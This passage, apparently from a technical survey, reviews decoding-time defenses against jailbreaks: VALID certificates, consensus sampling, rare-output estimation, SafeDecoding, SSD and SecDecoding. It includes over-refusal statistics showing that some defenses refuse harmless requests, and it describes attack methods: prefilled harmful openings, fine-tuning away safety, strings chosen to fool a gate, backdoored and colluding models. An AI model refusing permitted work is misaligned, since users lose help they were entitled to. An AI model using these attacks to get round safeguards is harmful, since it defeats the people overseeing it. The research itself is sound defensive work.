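The threshold grows with N because the log-ratio does. If the main model gives each token twice the guide's probability, the log-ratio is 10 after 10 tokens and 100 after 100, even though the answer is no further off topic.

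The probability that the user sees a particular answer y is then limited:

P(y shown | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The proof has two cases. If the gate rejects y for this prompt, the user never sees it. If the gate accepts y, step 3 implies that L(y | x), the probability that a single draw produces y, is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). There are at most T draws, so the user sees y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound doesn't depend on the prompt x, so it applies to every prompt, including jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

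Suppose that an answer has 20 tokens, k is 2, T is 1 and the main model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The result depends on the guide:

| Guide's probability per token | Log₂-ratio per token | Decision | Limit for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | Accept | 2⁴⁰ × 0.05²⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.01 | 3.32 | Reject | 2⁴⁰ × 0.01²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁸ |

The second answer can't appear in reply to this prompt, but it could in reply to another. The gate accepts it once the main model's probability falls to 0.04 per token. Over 20 tokens, that gives a limit of 0.04²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. To get the answer past the gate, an attacker therefore has to make the main model less likely to write it. Ordinary jailbreaks make the answer more likely, which makes rejection more certain. For example, an instruction to repeat "The cow drinks milk" makes that sentence very likely under the main model, so the gate is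 more likely to reject it than after a vague question about animals.

The limit is useful only if it is well below 1. With T = 1, this requires the geometric mean of the guide's token probabilities to be below 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.25 for k = 2 but only about 0.025 for k = 5.35. A high threshold therefore gives no protection against off-topic text whose tokens have fairly high probabilities under the guide.

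### The cost in rejected answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects:

| Permitted subject | Main model | Guide's parameters | Main off-topic material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2 2B | 34 million | Film reviews and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2 2B | 109 million | Posts on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama 3 8B | 184 million | Questions on other subjects |

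They first applied the gate to existing texts and set k so that it wrongly rejected 10% of the permitted ones. For all three subjects, at least 95% of the off-topic texts then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. This figure means little by itself because any particular long text is improbable, so it is better to compare the limit with the main model's own probability of writing the same text after an ordinary prompt. For medical questions, the limit was at least six orders of magnitude lower than that probability for 99% of off-topic answers, and the median difference was 24 orders of magnitude. The benefit may be larger, because a jailbreak could raise the main model's probability far above its ordinary value.

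The results were less consistent for answers that Llama 3 8B wrote itself. When the gate wrongly rejected 1% of permitted answers, the median limit was 10 orders of magnitude above the main model's ordinary probability. At 5% the median was 18 orders of magnitude below that probability, and at 10% it was 33 orders of magnitude below it. Even at 10%, at least a tenth of the answers had a limit well above the main model's ordinary probability.

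A developer could instead choose the limit first and accept the resulting rejection rate. Emde and colleagues use the term "domain certificate" for a limit that holds for every answer in a forbidden set, though in practice they check it on a finite test set. For medical questions, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ with a single draw meant wrongly rejecting about 15% of permitted answers.

They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the gate accepted the benchmark's written answer. The score was 73.4% without a gate, 66.7% with a certificate of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

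Allowing more draws (T = 5), with k above 2, roughly halved the rate of wrongful rejections while raising the limit only fivefold. This requires random sampling, because at a temperature near zero every draw would be nearly the same. The guide takes little compute compared with an 8-billion-parameter model, but the gate can only check a complete answer, so the system can't stream its output.

A small model trained only on the permitted subject might be simpler, since it would know little about anything else, but it did worse than a more general model when Emde and colleagues compared them on an artificial task, sorting numbers. The small model produced valid sequences in 60% to 67% of cases, and the more general model in 91% to 93%. The guide only needs to recognize the permitted subject, not answer questions well.

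### Why small limits can add up to a large one

The main weakness of VALID is that its certificate covers one answer at a time, not the total probability of all forbidden answers. For answers with N tokens, adding up the individual limits gives

2^(kN) · T · G(F),

where G(F) is the guide's total probability of writing any forbidden answer of that length. In the example with N = 20, k = 2 and T = 1, the first factor is about a trillion.

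Suppose any of 30 tokens would work at each of the 20 positions, and the guide gives each of them a probability of 0.01. There are then 3.5 × 10²⁹ forbidden answers, each with a limit of about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The limits add up to 38, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The guide would produce one of these answers only once in 29 billion attempts, so the actual risk may be tiny even though the certificate doesn't prove it.

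Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they would need this sum to limit the total risk. They base the certificate on the worst single answer because nobody can list or precisely define all the forbidden ones. One of their examples is therefore misleading. They suggest a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and tolerates one off-topic answer per year. But if a thousand different off-topic answers each had that probability on every request, the service would give about 300 off-topic answers per year.

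The guide is given only the answer, so it also misses harm that depends on the question. For example, "once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax reports but not about how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish statements that use similar words but have opposite meanings. A dangerous dose described in ordinary medical language could therefore pass. Emde and colleagues accept that VALID can probably keep a model on its subject but not align it.

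An attacker could also ask the main model to start its answer with a string that the guide gives a very high probability, which would lower the average log-ratio. The limit would still hold but would be higher for answers that contain such a string. Such a string is hard to find if the attacker can't see the guide's probabilities.

### Consensus sampling

A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject on which to train a guide. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, November 2025) instead compares several general models. The method assumes that some of the models are safe, but nobody needs to know which. It is meant for harm that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a vulnerability planted in a long program.

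The developer chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and computes the answer's probability under all the models. The chance of accepting the answer is

average of the s smallest probabilities / average of all the probabilities.

If no round accepts an answer, the system abstains.

Suppose that three models give a candidate probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.30, and s is 2. The two smallest average 0.02 and all three average 0.113, so the system accepts the candidate with a probability of 0.02 / 0.113, or about 0.18. The chance that a round draws and accepts it is 0.113 × 0.18, or 0.02. The third model's high probability makes the system draw the answer more often, but the lower acceptance rate cancels this out exactly. If all three models had given it 0.02, the system would draw it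 less often but always accept it.

In any round, the probability of producing an answer is the average of its s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed its average probability under the s models with the lowest risk. Adding this up over all harmful answers and R rounds gives the guarantee:

P(harmful answer) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

If R is 5 and two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, the system's risk is at most five in a million, even if the third model always answers harmfully. Unlike VALID's certificate, this limit covers the total probability of all harmful answers, and it holds for any definition of harm.

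However, the limit depends on the prompt, because the safe models receive it too. If a jailbreak works on most of the models, their average risk is high and the guarantee is weak. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, where an attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than k − s of the k models.

The models must also give substantial probability to the same answers. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each answer. The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round produces an answer and R is the number of rounds. If more than half the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap divided by s. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so ten rounds keep the probability of abstaining to at most 35%.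 Guaranteeing less than 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the risk limit to 44 times the safe models' average.

The overlap can be much smaller for long answers. Suppose two models each give equal probability to ten tokens at every position and share nine of them. Their overlap is 0.9 for one token but about 0.00003 for 100 tokens. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

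A test of consensus sampling used an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources used the model normally, while the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

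This was an easy test because the two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third put all its probability on the image it had made. In this set-up, Z is about 0.5, which predicts abstention rates of roughly 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%. Allowing for the small sample of 30 prompts, the results are consistent with these figures, but they don't show how often the procedure would abstain with independently developed models.

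### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), published in December, changes what happens when every round fails. Its method, reliable consensus sampling, keeps the rejected answers and selects up to s of them with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up all the model probabilities except the s smallest, and then returns the answer with the highest total. This eliminates abstention but adds a second term to the risk limit:

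P(harmful answer) ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that an answer from this final step is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible, which is reasonable only if R is large compared with 1/Z. If Z is 0.0001 and R is 9, the term is 0.999ρ, so the limit is hardly better than having no guarantee.

The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the output distributions of real ones. The reported "safe rate" is the share of runs that returned an answer from a safe model, whatever that answer contained. Subtracting this and the abstention rate from 100% gives the share of answers from unsafe models:

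| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Minority | Reliable consensus sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding | Reliable consensus sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant returned far more answers from safe models, but it also doubled the share of answers from unsafe ones. It is useful when a missing answer would be a serious problem, but abstaining is still better when a single harmful answer is much worse than no answer. Collusion hurts the original method because unsafe models can give safe answers almost no probability, which lowers the average of the s smallest probabilities.

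### Estimating very small probabilities

An upper limit can be far above the true probability, so some researchers try to estimate the probability itself. Random sampling works for common events but not for rare ones. In 65,536 draws, an event with a probability of either 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻²⁰ would almost certainly never occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random inputs, such as strings of English words or hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The model always picks its most probable token, so only the inputs are random. The result is an average over a defined set of inputs, whereas VALID limits the worst case over all prompts.

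The experiments used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input. For each combination, Wu and Hilton ran the model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times per token. The smallest measured probabilities are themselves uncertain, because a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

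The most accurate methods tested used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the inputs that trigger the event have a total probability of 10⁻⁷, and the new distribution makes each of them 100,000 times as likely. About 1% of draws then trigger the event. Counting each of these draws as 1/100,000 of a draw gives an estimate of 0.01 × 0.00001, or 10⁻⁷, which matches the original probability.

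A suitable distribution is hard to find. One version uses gradients to estimate how much each possible input token raises the target's logit, treating every position separately. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk, using a technique adapted from a program that searches for jailbreaks. The first version was more accurate for the smaller models and the random walk for the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

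Both versions have to find an input that triggers the event, but quadratic logit decomposition does not. It records the hidden states for n ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With n = 65,536, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

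Wu and Hilton measured the error of an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The error measure is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, so it penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. Both kinds of importance sampling had lower average errors than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than a simple method based on the normal distribution.

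This ranking depends on a correction that developers couldn't use in practice. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the test without this adjustment, using an error measure that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events. Quadratic logit decomposition didn't, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones.

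Parulekar and Liu also tried reaching the rare event in stages. Their method starts with many hidden states and keeps those in which the target's logit is closest to being the highest. It copies these states, varies the copies while keeping them similar to ordinary states, and repeats the process until the target's logit is the highest. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. For example, six stages that each keep a tenth of the states give an estimate of one in a million.

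When errors in both directions counted about equally, this method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition did better because its estimates were usually too high. This method's errors also varied more from token to token, and it severely underestimated some probabilities. A method that tends to overestimate may therefore be better for a safety audit.

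None of these experiments involved harmful answers. Wu and Hilton note that a developer could easily filter out a single dangerous token, and that the outputs people worry about are usually long. The case for methods that don't search for inputs that produce the output is partly theoretical. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating the output's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

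Other work estimates the chance of a harmful full-length answer to a given prompt. Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and others (2026) alter a model's hidden states so that it writes harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each harmful answer has a weight of one in a million, the original model's risk is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. This takes far fewer samples than drawing answers from the original model.

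Jones and others (2025) use a small set of test prompts to forecast risk in a public service, which receives many more prompts. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, the method estimates how often each test prompt leads to the unwanted behavior under repeated sampling. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast how the risk grows with the number of prompts. The forecast is reliable only if the later prompts resemble those in the test, which is unlikely when attackers are searching for new jailbreaks.

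## Raising the chance of a refusal in the first tokens (from 2024)

Xu and colleagues found that the tokens that begin a refusal are still among the more likely first tokens during a jailbreak. Their method, SafeDecoding (2024), therefore raises the probability of a refusal in the first two tokens of an answer, and the model then writes the rest as usual.

### How SafeDecoding picks two tokens

Like DExperts, SafeDecoding uses an expert model. Its expert is a copy of the original model with extra training on refusals. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, including fraud, weapons and self-harm. They had the original model answer each request twice and used GPT-4 to discard any answer that didn't clearly refuse. That left at most 72 examples, and training took less than a minute. They avoided public datasets because training on text the original model didn't write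 can change which first tokens the expert gives high probability. The only tokens to which both models give high probability might then be ones that make no sense in context.

For each of the first two tokens, SafeDecoding works as follows:

1. Run both models on the text so far and rank each model's tokens by probability.
2. Take the top k tokens from each ranking, using the smallest k for which the two lists share at least five tokens. Discard all tokens that aren't on both lists.
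3. Give each remaining token the score p + a(p_expert − p), where p is its probability under the original model, p_expert is its probability under the expert, and a sets the strength.
4. Rescale the scores to sum to 1 and pick a token.

Step 2 removes tokens that only one model ranks near the top. Suppose two shared tokens were enough. If the original model's top three are "Sure", "Here" and "Sorry", and the expert's are "Sorry", "I" and "Sure", the top-two lists have nothing in common. The top-three lists share "Sure" and "Sorry", so SafeDecoding would choose between those.

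The table shows the scores for a harmful request, leaving out step 2 for simplicity.

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Score with a = 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| Score with a = 3 | −1.45 | 2.45 | 0 |

With a = 0.5, the score is the average of the two probabilities, and "Sorry" scores slightly higher than "Sure". For a harmless request, the two models' probabilities are mostly similar, so the scores change little. If the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 and the expert gives it 0.90, the score for "Sure" is still 0.80 with a = 3.

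### Negative scores

When a is greater than 1, a score can be negative, which makes it invalid as a probability. With the default strength of 3, a token's score is negative whenever the expert gives it less than two-thirds of the probability that the original model does. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalize the scores. Dividing by the sum doesn't help, because the scores already sum to 1, so a score of −1.45 stays the same.

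The problem didn't affect the main experiments because they used greedy decoding, which needs only the order of the scores. "Sorry" clearly comes first in this example. A developer who wants to sample randomly needs valid probabilities, and so has to decide what to do with the negative values. Setting them to zero would make "Sorry" certain here.

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, suggest applying softmax to the scores instead. If "Sure" and "Sorry" are the only candidates, this gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98. But softmax treats the scores as logits, and it flattens scores between 0 and 1 because they are so close together. Suppose both models give "Sure" 0.95 and "Sorry" 0.01 after a harmless question. The scores are then also 0.95 and 0.01. Softmax turns them into 0.72 and 0.28, so more than a quarter of the answers would begin with "Sorry".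 Setting negative scores to zero avoids this.

### Results in 2024

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on five open models with 7 billion parameters, using six kinds of jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". Averaging their results over the six attacks gives these success rates:

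| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| Guanaco | 84.5% | 9.3% |
| Falcon | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Dolphin | 92.3% | 56.2% |

SafeDecoding was much weaker on Dolphin, an "uncensored" model that rarely refuses anything. To get refusals for training the expert model, Xu and colleagues had to instruct Dolphin to reject requests. Even with SafeDecoding, one of the six attacks succeeded every time.

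Limiting the expert's influence to two tokens preserved most of the original model's usefulness. On MT-Bench, a general test of helpfulness scored out of 10, Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. The time per token rose by 7% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2. Used alone, Vicuna's expert scored only 3.46 and also refused harmless requests.

Refusal phrases are an imperfect measure of safety, because an answer can contain both an apology and harmful instructions. SafeDecoding lowered the success rate of one attack on Guanaco from 100% to 2%, but the answers' average harm score, which GPT-4 rated on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.34 to 2.54. Many answers must therefore have contained both a refusal phrase and something GPT-4 considered harmful. Xu and colleagues also found that 31 of 250 answers, or about one in eight, began by refusing and then complied,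 though they describe such cases as rare.

### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why two tokens can matter so much. The researchers compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained versions and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of an answer. They call this shallow safety alignment.

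The researchers used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At every position in these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token distribution and the pretrained model's. The divergence was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Suppose the chat model gives a refusal opening a probability of 0.99 and a compliant one 0.01, while the pretrained model gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The KL divergence is 1.14. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might give the two leading candidates 0.90 and 0.10, and the pretrained model 0.88 and 0.12. The KL divergence is now only 0.002, so the chat model continues the harmful answer almost as a model without safety training would.

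Qi and colleagues then tested how much a refusal opening protects a model by itself. They forced pretrained models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase and let them write the rest. They used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful.

| Forced opening | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
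| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary text, people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a pretrained model learns this pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings more likely. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

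The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning that it would need to recover from.

### Why early steering works, and why it is fragile

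The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a compliant opening multiplied by the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the product is 0.0009, and the model passes ordinary safety tests. A jailbreak that raises the probability of a compliant opening to 0.8 raises the product to 0.72, while the probability of a harmful continuation stays at 0.9. SafeDecoding counters this by lowering the probability of a compliant opening.

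The second number stays at 0.9, which makes the defense fragile. In some settings, an attacker can write the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there. Qi and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers in close to zero percent of cases without such an opening, 42.1% after five tokens of harmful text, and 57.0% after 40.

SafeDecoding gave almost no protection when Wang, Zhu and Cheng repeated this test with ten tokens of harmful text already in place. With the method, the attack success rate went from 33.0% to 33.9% on Llama 2 7B and from 68.2% to 64.6% on Vicuna. SafeDecoding still steered two tokens, but they came too late to determine whether the model would refuse.

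Shallow alignment also makes safety training easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The probabilities of the early tokens changed most, and limiting how much training could change them for the first five tokens kept the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for standard training on the same examples.

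The paper's main remedy is to train on "safety recovery" examples, in which the model has to refuse after part of a harmful answer. The training data included 256 harmful requests with harmful answers and refusals. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The data also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep the model useful.

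| Test | Original Llama 2 chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of harmful text in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens of harmful text in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized jailbreak prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Helpfulness fell slightly, from a 51.8% to a 49.5% win rate against an older OpenAI model. Safety improved much less for optimized prompts than for harmful openings, so training a model to recover doesn't stop every kind of jailbreak. This training also means changing the model's weights, which SafeDecoding was meant to avoid.

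### Later tests of SafeDecoding

The 2024 results didn't hold up in a test from January 2026. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeDecoding and other defenses with their own detection method, SafeProbing. They used SafeDecoding's default settings and trained new experts with its published scripts. The table shows defense success, the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe answer.

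| Model and defense | Average over seven jailbreaks | Plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defense | 31.0 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SafeDecoding | 32.7 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B, no defense | 12.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SafeDecoding | 19.3 | 63.3 |

With SafeDecoding, about two-thirds of the jailbreaks still worked on Qwen2.5 and four-fifths on Mistral. On Qwen2.5, defense success fell from 93.8% to 67.5% for one attack, while the average over the other six rose from 20.5% to 26.9%. Even that gain is far smaller than the improvement in 2024.

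Newer attacks explain only part of the difference, because some attack methods appear in both studies. One of them succeeded on Vicuna 88% of the time without a defense and never with SafeDecoding. In the 2026 test on Mistral, it succeeded 88.5% of the time without a defense and 83.5% with SafeDecoding. The studies also used different models, experts and scoring. Zhao and colleagues scored answers with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which classifies an answer by its content instead of checking for refusal phrases. Their experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

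An earlier test in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) also found little benefit. SafeDecoding at its default settings kept the model helpful but improved its safety only slightly, and the model scored very low on adult content.

The effect of the scoring method is clearest in tests of over-refusal. Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested Llama 2 7B on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game. SafeDecoding raised false refusals from 20.0% to 28.4% when a language model classified the answers, and from 26.8% to 65.6% when a search for refusal phrases was used instead. With SafeDecoding, therefore, at least 37 of every 100 answers contained a refusal phrase but were not classified as refusals by the language model. Steering the first tokens seems to add apologetic wording to answers that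 still help the user, so a phrase search would exaggerate both the protection and the over-refusal.

The worst figures for SafeDecoding come from *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi at Amazon, which averages results for three models. The precision and recall it reports imply that SafeDecoding refused about 68% of the harmless messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, compared with about 2% for greedy decoding. (The paper gives a false-positive rate of 62.9%, apparently because it divides by all messages instead of the harmless ones.) The true rate is probably lower because the paper counted refusals by matching phrases, but a difference this large suggests that over-refusal was a real problem.

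Chiniya and colleagues propose forcing the model to open with a refusal such as "Sorry, I can't" only when a separate detector flags the prompt. On ToxicChat, this method refused far fewer harmless messages than SafeDecoding but missed 27.3% of the harmful ones, compared with 7.4% for SafeDecoding. The detector added 13 to 18 milliseconds before the first token. They say the method guarantees first-token safety because no sampling setting can change the forced opening. The guarantee doesn't cover later tokens, and 31 of the answers that Xu and colleagues examined opened with a refusal and then complied.

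### Switching between two ways of steering

Methods from 2025 keep steering after the first tokens. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (SSD) gives a large model the benefit of recovery training without retraining it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng gave this training to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and used TinyLlama as the expert for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

Using the small expert in SafeDecoding's formula for the whole answer didn't work. A high strength badly reduced the large model's math scores, because TinyLlama is poor at math, and a low strength gave too little protection. SSD therefore changes its behavior depending on how closely the two models agree.

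The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass. SSD combines the two models' probabilities with the same formula as SafeDecoding, then accepts or replaces each drafted token. After each group of tokens, it computes the match ratio, which is the share of the group that came from the small model's draft. If five of seven tokens came from the draft, the ratio is 0.71. The ratio was high on math problems but clearly lower on harmful requests where a harmful answer had already begun, especially near the start, because the small model began to refuse and the large one didn't.

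While the ratio is high, SSD chooses from the tokens that both models rank near the top and gives the expert little weight. If the large model's most likely tokens aren't among them, SSD uses the large model's own list, so the weaker model can't block a good answer. When the ratio drops, SSD gives the expert more weight and chooses from all tokens near the top of either list, because the overlap might leave out a refusal token that the large model gives a very low probability.

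For Llama 2, the two strengths were 0.3 and 0.8. In the earlier example, a strength of 0.3 gives "Sure" a score of 0.575 and "Sorry" 0.29, so the answer would still begin with "Sure". At 0.8, "Sure" scores 0.20 and "Sorry" 0.69, so it would begin with "Sorry". SSD starts at the lower strength, so a harmful answer can run for a few tokens before SSD switches to the higher one. The expert must then be able to stop an answer that has already begun, and the user might see those first words if the reply is streamed.

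The table shows attack success after 10 and 40 tokens of harmful text:

| Model | Defense | 10 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 33.0% | 34.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | SafeDecoding | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Recovery training | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | SSD | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Vicuna | None | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| Vicuna | SafeDecoding | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| Vicuna | Recovery training | 20.6% | 25.5% |
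| Vicuna | SSD | 10.9% | 14.6% |

SSD protected Llama 2 about as well as retraining the large model did, and protected Vicuna better. False refusals on XSTest rose only from 20.0% to 20.8% for Llama 2 7B, as judged by a language model. Drafting also cut the time per token by 8% to 29%.

With its small expert, SSD lowered the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on a set of math problems from 32.3 to 26.5, while SafeDecoding lowered it only to 31.5. Against other jailbreaks on Vicuna, SSD did slightly worse than SafeDecoding, possibly because TinyLlama and Vicuna have very different conversational styles. The two models must also share a vocabulary, since SSD compares their probabilities token by token.

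### Steering that fades as the answer grows

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SecDecoding*, use two small models to steer a large one. The first is an ordinary small model, and the second is a copy trained to refuse harmful requests. At position t, the next token comes from

softmax(z + αₜ(z_expert − z_base)),

where z contains the large model's logits, and z_expert and z_base contain those of the two small models. The structure is the same as in DExperts, with the untrained small model in place of the anti-expert. Because the formula adds logits instead of probabilities, it never produces negative probabilities.

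The strength αₜ changes at every token:

αₜ = 10 × (1 − e^(−10dₜ)) × e^(−0.05(t−1)).

Here dₜ measures how much the two small models differ on a list of tokens that often appear in refusals. It is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for those tokens, leaving out any that both models give a very low probability. If the small expert raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.85 and the other listed tokens have the same probability in both models, dₜ is 0.80 and the middle factor is almost 1. If all the listed tokens have the same probability in both models, dₜ is zero and the large model's distribution doesn't change.

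The last factor halves the strength about every 14 tokens. With dₜ at 0.80, the strength is 10 at the first token, 3.7 at the 21st, 0.5 at the 61st and 0.07 at the 101st. SecDecoding switches off when the strength falls below one millionth, after about 320 tokens at the latest. It can therefore correct an answer well after the second token, but it has little influence late in a long one.

At a strength of 10, if the small expert doubles the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" compared with the small base model, SecDecoding multiplies the large model's odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This can overcome a strong preference for complying, but it can also magnify small errors in the expert.

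Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the method with seven kinds of jailbreak. The average success rates were:

| Target model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 71% | 12% |

The largest gains were on the two big models, where SafeDecoding did poorly. All the models tested except Qwen2 7B were versions with weak or no safety training, so the results show that a model with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can make a model about 50 times its size refuse.

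The safety of the answers is less certain, because the test again counted any answer with a refusal phrase as a successful defense. A method that makes refusal phrases much more likely will do well on this measure. SafeDecoding's 13% on Qwen2 7B also looks far better than the result of Zhao and colleagues on the newer Qwen2.5 7B, where two-thirds of attacks succeeded under a content-based classifier. The attacks also differed, but the contrast is a reason to run a content-based test of SecDecoding.

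Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Root Defense Strategies*, propose a method that steers every token of the answer. At each step, it takes the model's most probable candidates, scores each with a small classifier applied to hidden states, and picks the one with the safest score. They found that the classifier couldn't reliably label individual tokens as harmful or harmless. But after a harmful request, it tended to rank tokens that continued a refusal as safer than tokens that continued a harmful answer, which is enough to choose between candidates. They check every token because, as Qi and colleagues also argue, a safe token now doesn't guarantee a safe one later.

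### Reasoning models

For reasoning models, the first token usually begins the written reasoning instead of the answer. Yang, Yu and colleagues studied this in *First Token Matters* (September 2026), using two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). Nearly all replies to harmful requests began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In one measurement, these two tokens had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and "I" had almost none.

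SafeDecoding amplifies refusal openings that are already fairly likely, and here there are almost none. The first token is also a poor predictor of refusal, because the model begins the same way whether or not it goes on to refuse. Yang and colleagues didn't test SafeDecoding, but it steers only the first two tokens, so it would probably stop before the reasoning reached the question of safety.

Forcing the reasoning to start with the word "Safety" cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen-based one. Longer openings weren't consistently better. The eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first." reduced harmful answers only to 10.5% and 24.6%.

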